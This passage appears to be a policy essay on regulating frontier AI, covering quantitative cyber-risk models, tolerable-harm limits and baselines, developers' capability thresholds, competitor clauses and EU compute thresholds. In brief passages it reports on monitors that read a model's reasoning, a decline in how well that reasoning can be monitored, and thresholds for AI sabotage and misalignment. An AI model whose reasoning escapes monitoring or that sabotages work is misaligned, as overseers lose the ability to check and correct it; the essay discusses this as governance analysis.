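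The researchers then estimated how AI would change each factor, depending on how well a model does on two tests. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find flaws. For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and then gave a second set. The other eight scenarios would have required thousands more estimates, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five experts. They combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each estimated range to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

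Estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a regulator can't assume that the chance of success is always the factor to monitor.

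Both groups of experts assessed the ransomware scenario. On average, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' estimates. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiplied, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers can get around all safeguards and leave out improvements in defences, both of which raise the estimates.

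Halstead and Righetti use a simpler model for worms. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch a data-destroying worm by the chance that at least one would want to, which gives a yearly probability of attack, *p*. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then:

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

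Adding the five probabilities would count some years more than once, because more than one class might attack in the same year. Multiplying the probability that at least one class attacks during the year by the damage from an attack gives the expected harm from the year's first major worm.

The estimates compare two worlds. In the first, AI makes no further progress. In the second, an open-weight model without safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. This condition could almost serve as a capability threshold as it stands, since researchers could check it in a controlled study. Expected damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in the second world, and the estimates' 90% confidence intervals span one to two orders of magnitude.

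Only 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters" (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments) answered the first round of the underlying survey. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI reached this level, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. The two groups largely agreed on how much AI would multiply the risk, but the experts thought the risk itself was much higher.

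Their median forecasts of when AI would reach this level were 2029 or later, but the survey took place before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already qualify if someone released it as open weights without safeguards.

### Deciding how much harm is tolerable

A risk model can estimate harm, but someone still has to decide how much harm to accept. Halstead and Righetti find little agreement on this. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. As Halstead and Righetti describe them, both figures give an amount of damage but no likelihood, so neither can be used directly in the formula.

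According to Koessler and colleagues, some regulators in other industries have set limits by looking at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving, while most seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. But these limits vary enormously. The accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

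A few regulators weigh costs and benefits. The maritime industry borrowed aviation's acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also want this decided before anyone estimates the risk of a particular release, since a company that already has the estimate has a strong incentive to call the risk acceptable.

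The limit on added risk should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that raising deaths from heart attacks by 5% would be far worse than raising deaths from shark attacks by the same percentage. Similarly, a rule against "doubling the risk" would allow much more added harm from common types of attack than from rare ones.

### The choice of baseline

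In the worked example, the government measured added harm against a world without AI, in which 1% of attacks succeeded. Suppose a company releases a model that raises success to exactly 1.75%. If the government compares the next model with that one, the baseline becomes $350 million of expected harm a year, and the permitted increase of $150 million lets success rise to 2.5%. The model after that may raise it to 3.25%. Because the rule limits each increase but not the total, every release can pass the same test while expected harm grows, after ten such steps, to $1.7 billion a year, $1.5 billion more than at the start.

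*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers already use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. It warns that shifting baselines could let total risk grow without anyone noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects most strongly to developers who justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one, because they can't withdraw a model if the comparison is wrong. Koessler and colleagues add that companies might include the models they expect rivals to release in their baselines, in which case each could act recklessly because it expects the others to.

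The table compares three possible baselines, using the figures from the worked example. For the fixed date, we assume that the models available that day had already raised success to 1.4%.

| Baseline | Highest tolerable chance of success | Early and late entrants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.75% | Same limit for everyone | May keep out a newcomer whose ability attackers can already get elsewhere |
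| Models available on a fixed date | 2.15% | Same limit for everyone after the date; earlier models are accepted as they are | Favours companies that released before the date; every new date can raise the limit |
| Models available now | 1.75%, then 2.5%, then 3.25% and so on | Early entrants face a stricter limit; late entrants can match whatever is on sale | Total harm can keep rising |

A no-AI baseline gives the most equal treatment over time. The first company to release a model doesn't use up the allowance, because an attacker needs only one capable model. A second model with the same ability adds little harm, provided it doesn't also draw in more attackers. (Harms that no single model causes need a different kind of limit.)

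If anyone can already download a model above the limit, such as one that raises success to 3%, keeping an equally capable new model off the market protects almost nobody. The baseline is also becoming harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues relied largely on crime data from before attackers used AI widely, and such data will become less useful each year as both crime and defences change.

Comparing a model with those already available better shows what restricting it would achieve. Anthropic relied on this comparison when it objected to the order against Fable 5, and the comparison is a good argument against withdrawing one model alone. As a general rule, however, it would let one careless release raise the limit for everyone. Company policies that relax when a rival releases a risky model have the same problem. The rule would also treat identical models differently depending on when they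 were released. In the example, a model that raises success to 2% would fail if it came first but pass if it came second.

A baseline set at a fixed date doesn't drift continuously and is easier to observe than a world without AI. The EU code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model uses such a date for some of its reference models. But the choice of date can decide which companies gain, because a model released the week before is part of the baseline, while a comparable one released the week after has to pass the test.

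The regulator should probably keep the limit on total harm fixed and use existing models only to check that comparable models are treated alike. If a new model fails the test and a comparable one is already available, the regulator should review the older model too, and restrict both or neither. This can work for models that run on a company's own service. If the older model is open-weight, nobody can recall it, so the regulator has to choose between allowing the new model and restricting it for very little benefit.

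### Whether the estimates are good enough for a rule

The main objection to this method is that the numbers are too uncertain. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers.

In the worked example, the highest tolerable chance of success is 1.75% if there are 200 attempts a year. It rises to 3% with 75 attempts and falls to 1.3% with 500, the ends of the range Murray and colleagues give for one ransomware group. The damage per attack is also uncertain, and may be even harder to estimate. Companies could exploit this uncertainty by choosing convenient assumptions, which Koessler and colleagues fear would give a low estimate "an added veneer of plausibility".

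An average can also obscure the risk of a disaster. A 1% chance of losing $15 billion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $150 million, but a government may worry much more about the first. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of losses above a given amount.

Some critics agree that numbers are needed but doubt that long chains of estimates are the way to get them. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about the same research programme, one commenter suggested telling experts everything a model can do and asking them directly for the yearly risk. Halstead and Righetti tried direct questions as well as their risk model, with mixed results. Answers about the chance of a $10 billion worm implied baseline damage of about $1 billion to $2.4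 billion a year, roughly in line with the historical record. But when they asked about total damage from all such worms, the median answers were $10 billion and $15 billion a year, which they considered implausible. Direct questions are quicker, but they make it harder to find where an estimate went wrong.

The best reply to the objection is that a rule written in words depends on the same guesses. An official who must restrict any model that gives "significant help" to cybercriminals still has to judge how many criminals would use it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, but doesn't have to write any of this down. Halstead and Righetti argue that such judgments are just as open to bias, and that numbers at least make it clear where people disagree. With written estimates, a developer can also check whether the regulator made the same assumptions about the developer's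 model as about a rival's.

Uncertainty in risk estimates threatens equal treatment less than it threatens accuracy. If a regulator overestimates the number of attacks, its threshold will be too strict for every model, so comparable models will still be treated alike. This requires everyone to use the same risk model. If each developer produces its own, a tenfold disagreement between estimates could put two similar AI models under very different rules.

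Current estimates can identify which abilities should have a threshold and roughly how much harm is at stake, but they are too imprecise to justify treating a model that raises an attacker's chance of success to 1.8% differently from one that raises it to 1.7%.

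## How developers write their own capability thresholds

Estimates of harm are still too rough to set exact thresholds, so the companies that build frontier models mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. Each company judges its own models against its own descriptions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

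Three of the policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has been in its second version since April 2025; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April.

### The three frameworks side by side

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In April 2026 it also introduced "tracked" levels in some areas, according to a later addition to Google DeepMind (2025).

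Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for AI systems that have enough trust and access to sabotage important work. It has no threshold for cyberattacks.

The table gives Google DeepMind's levels in the wording from version 3.0 (September 2025). Version 3.1 merged the levels for AI research with those for misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend), according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

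| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
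| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | High: helps people with basic training create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without humans | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
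| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can fully automate any Google team that improves AI |
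| Evidence | The company's own determination, without fixed tests | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Early-warning evaluations, then a wider assessment of whether the risk is acceptable |
| What follows | Weapons: filters, vetted access and security at least as strong as before. AI research: full logging of AI development, security research, alignment tests and published reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release |

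The companies agree most closely on known biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask whether a model gives real help to people with basic technical training. They differ more on new weapons. If a model could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team of recent PhDs, but gave little help to an actual specialist, it would meet Anthropic's threshold. It would not reach OpenAI's Critical level unless it could also do the whole job without people.

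Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures its High level in biology against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares a model's help with new weapons to the help the best AI models of 2023 could give.

Developers' thresholds for AI research are far apart. Suppose automation makes a company's models improve three times as fast. That would probably meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling. It would not meet the speed test for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold increase was "substantial".

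Developers also track different risks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from the risks it tracks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

### How sure a company must be

A threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and companies have handled these cases differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments. Because of this doubt, OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

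Anthropic used to set a similar burden of proof. From October 2024, its policy required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Its current threshold for AI research is met only if the company determines that a model or the pace of progress has reached it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on each risk assessment.

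In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage. In November, it said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the current threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". If Anthropic had applied the test that OpenAI used for Astra in August, it might have had to treat Mythos 5.2 as having passed the threshold.

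Anthropic makes a reasonable argument against fixed tests, which is that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that the most accurate tests change often. But without fixed tests, an outsider can't tell from a published score whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Similar models with different labels

On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after raising the possibility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. In expert-led tests, it built working exploits for flaws it found in a browser and the core of an operating system, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the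 First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the same rating, and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported test results that supported the rating for both models.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical label. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and made the rest broadly available. The new protections included monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could interrupt risky activity. According to InfoQ, the model's system card, the safety document published with it, reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra through that reasoning.

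Anthropic's strongest models have no corresponding label because its policy has no cyber threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol and the earlier Mythos Preview performed similarly on the ExploitBench test, but OpenAI rated Sol High and Mythos Preview had no cyber rating under Anthropic's policy. The labels alone would mislead a reader about which model was more restricted. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, while OpenAI released Sol broadly after a short preview.

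The US government had Mythos 5 taken offline in June, partly over its cyber abilities, but Anthropic still did not add a cyber threshold when it revised its policy on 8 July. It reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other risks elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to cover them in practice. He is right if regulators are going to rely on the policy. A law that required government testing for every model over its developer's highest cyber threshold would apply to GPT-6 Astra but to no Anthropic model, and it would reward companies for leaving thresholds out.

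The thresholds for AI research produced another mismatch in November. On the 10th, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) grouped its self-improvement tests under the High level, although it had separate tests for Critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The two companies may have been at different stages, but comparing their labels can't show whether they were, because the thresholds measure different things.

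### Thresholds met by observation and by expectation

A company can declare a threshold met because a model has already shown the ability, or because the company expects a future model to have it. Anthropic's November declaration was a forecast. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" finding counts as an observation, since it concerned an existing model that testers could examine further.

Under Anthropic's policy, the AI research threshold is met if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI abilities improve. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

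Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate squares that figure:

**9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year**

In July, Anthropic clarified that AI does not meet the threshold just by making progress faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose research was about to slow to half its historical pace, and AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would have doubled the rate but would not meet the threshold, because progress would be no faster than its historical pace. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of a process in which AI dramatically speeds up its own improvement, and concedes that this has been hard to define.

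Observation did not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold baseline above, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year, against the 81-fold gain required. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the line. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

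METR's later estimate for October was that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On the same baseline, that means a gain of 17-fold to 729-fold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, interprets METR's findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed.

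Anthropic arrived at the same label differently. On 2 November, it said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Mythos 5.2 could therefore fall short of the threshold even though the company as a whole had met it.

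Developers have good reason to act on forecasts. Zinner points out that by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. If protections take months to build, a company that waits for observed results will finish them too late.

Outsiders can check an observed result much more easily than a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, so the public has little evidence for judging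 the decision.

Forecasts are also a weak basis for treating companies alike. Two developers with identical models and records could face different rules because one was more optimistic or more candid. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring all developers to extend the observed trend by the same method over the same period and publish the result.

It is also unclear what an expected threshold should trigger. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. If the crossing depends on models that do not exist yet, the rule may not apply to any current model. A regulator that adopts expected thresholds would need to attach duties to the developer as well as to the model.

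### Clauses about competitors

All three companies have made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to growing pressure on companies to release models quickly.

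Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with a list of measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do and a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the more demanding list unilaterally.

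Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model and no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections before going ahead.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak protections, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company. If it goes ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors'.

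Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since withdrawing one of several comparable models likewise protects few people while the others remain available.

Such clauses tie a company's standard to that of its weakest competitor. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. One releases its model without safeguards, another loosens its safeguards in response, and the third keeps its filters because its policy has no competitor clause. Users then get three levels of protection for the same capability, even if every company has followed its own policy. The clauses also require each company to judge how dangerous a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, often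 without access to the evidence. Because companies label capability levels differently, a rival's own rating may not help much.

A binding rule for all leading developers would remove much of the reason for these clauses. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

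### Whether regulators should adopt the companies' thresholds

Company frameworks have already influenced the law. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the California and New York laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act, and California now requires large developers to publish one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach of letting companies design their own risk practices while public bodies check what they claim. The companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and a government that writes detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones.

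Companies can also correct mistakes faster than most legislatures could. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions fixed ambiguities in the AI research threshold.

The drawback of that speed is that companies can rewrite a threshold just as their models approach it. Anthropic's July revision ruled out one way of meeting the AI research threshold, and four months later the company declared the threshold met. The declaration suggests that Anthropic was not trying to avoid the threshold, but a regulator can't assume that every developer will be as forthcoming. The consequences of crossing a threshold can be vague too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how certain the company must be that the safeguards work.

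Checking companies' claims, as California intends, improves honesty but does not produce equal treatment. OpenAI could rate a model Critical while Anthropic gave a comparable model no cyber rating, and both would pass inspection if they had followed their own rules correctly.

There is therefore a strong case for a shared definition if the aim is to treat comparable models alike. The main risk is that a mistake in it would affect every developer at once and probably take longer to correct. The regulator can limit this risk by standardising only the description of the ability, what counts as evidence and the rule for doubtful cases. Companies could still choose how to meet the resulting duties and set stricter thresholds for themselves.

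OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity would be a useful starting point because it describes what a model does and to what kind of target, without reference to other models. But a regulator would have to specify how many systems count as "many" and define "hardened" before two testing teams could reliably give the same model the same label.

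## Using training compute as a first filter

A regulator with a clear description of a dangerous ability still has to decide which models to test for it. Full evaluations are too slow to run on every model, so the EU, California and New York all begin with training compute. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to whether two models are alike.

### Estimating training compute

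A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives a simple approximation:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula for large language models of a common design. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

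**6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP**

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, uses only some of its parameters for each token. The formula should include only these active parameters, of which there are 37 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama had similar scores on many tests, although Llama took more than eleven times as much compute. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between them. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 also depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion would give about 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Llama's total.

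A developer can also work from its hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 processor-hours on chips capable of 300 trillion operations per second, running at half speed:

**200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP**

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. A large gap between the two could reveal a mistake or a false report.

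The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Suppose two developers each use 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. One estimates 8.0 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25. Both estimates are within the margin, but only the second developer has reason to notify the Commission.

### The EU's rule in full

The AI Act's extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a group defined by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. (A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps the Commission decide whether something is a general-purpose model at all.)

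Developers plan their computing budgets well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has not begun. If it is below, the provider has to keep track of the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold.

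The total depends on what counts as training. The Commission's general rule is to include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows some large exceptions.

| Use of computing | Included in the total? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that the provider keeps private, including data it throws away | Yes |
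| Training another model whose parameters become part of the new one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers during later training | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

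A provider that contests the presumption must supply evidence with its notification, such as actual or forecast test results. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, those duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

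The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" to rise. A provider could therefore successfully argue that its model is not high-impact even if the same model would have counted as high-impact two years earlier, as can happen under any relative definition.

To designate a model below the compute threshold, the European Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The Act's recital on designation, as given in Mishcon de Reya's guide, adds the number of business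 and end users. For models that run AI agents, the Commission advises that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive. From six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Commission could have treated DeepSeek-V3 like Llama 3.1 405B by designating it. But designation requires officials to notice the model and make a case, whereas Meta's model is covered automatically because its training compute exceeds the threshold.

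A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new version does too. If the original had systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. It expected few modifications to reach the limit at first.

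If the original provider does the extra training, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to the model's total. The same improvement can therefore have different legal effects depending on who makes it.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mostly bought time. The compute threshold was still 10^25 in October, according to Rijo.

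Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2027 to make models comply if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. A comparable model released in September 2025 had to meet the same duties immediately, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

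### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. For example, choosing training data more carefully, including by removing duplicates, lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens (Hooker, 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*).

A fixed compute threshold can cover the first model to reach an ability but miss later models that match it with less training compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate used as an example in Anthropic's policy, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later.

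Computing also gets cheaper. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They cited an estimate that the performance of AI processors per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. As prices fall, a compute threshold exempts fewer small companies each year, which weakens one of its attractions.

### Training on another model's outputs

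In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and staff at Google DeepMind. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly this way.

An example with invented figures shows what the EU's exception for parent models can do. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company has the teacher write a trillion tokens of private training text. Writing takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. It then trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including this text, for 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official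 total is:

**(8 × 10^23) + (2.4 × 10^24) = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP**

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. If the teacher model's training compute counted too, the total would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

The Commission has a practical reason for leaving out the teacher's compute, since the student's developer may not know how much compute a rival used to train the teacher. But the exception applies to one of the most effective ways to make a small model nearly as capable as a large one. It may also lead to unequal treatment. The Commission regards a provider's later development of its own model as part of the same model, and mentions distillation when discussing this. If a company distils its own model, the student may therefore be covered too, while a rival that trains on the same outputs starts a new count.

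### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Developers now use it to train models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it thinks OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that spending that extra compute on ordinary training would have made almost no difference.

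DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as the original training. An outside company doing this work would have stayed below the EU's one-third limit, and so would not have become the provider of the new model. Total training compute would also have stayed well below 10^25 FLOP, at about 3.9 × 10^24.

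When the EU drafted the Act, the main training run accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. By 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the main run grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started with a tenth of the main run's compute would catch up in about four to seven months. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, but a count that leaves out reinforcement learning is now hard to defend.

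Counting the compute used for reasoning does not make total compute a reliable guide to ability, because a FLOP used for reasoning can add much more ability than a FLOP used in the main training run. Two models with equal totals may therefore differ in ability if their developers split the compute differently.

### More computing at the time of use

Training compute also leaves out the extra time, repeated attempts and tools that a model may get when people use it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing during use could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as one above it. In one published test, performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in computing. But an older model may be unable to make good use of that much, and developers may need to do considerable research to get past the point where gains level off.

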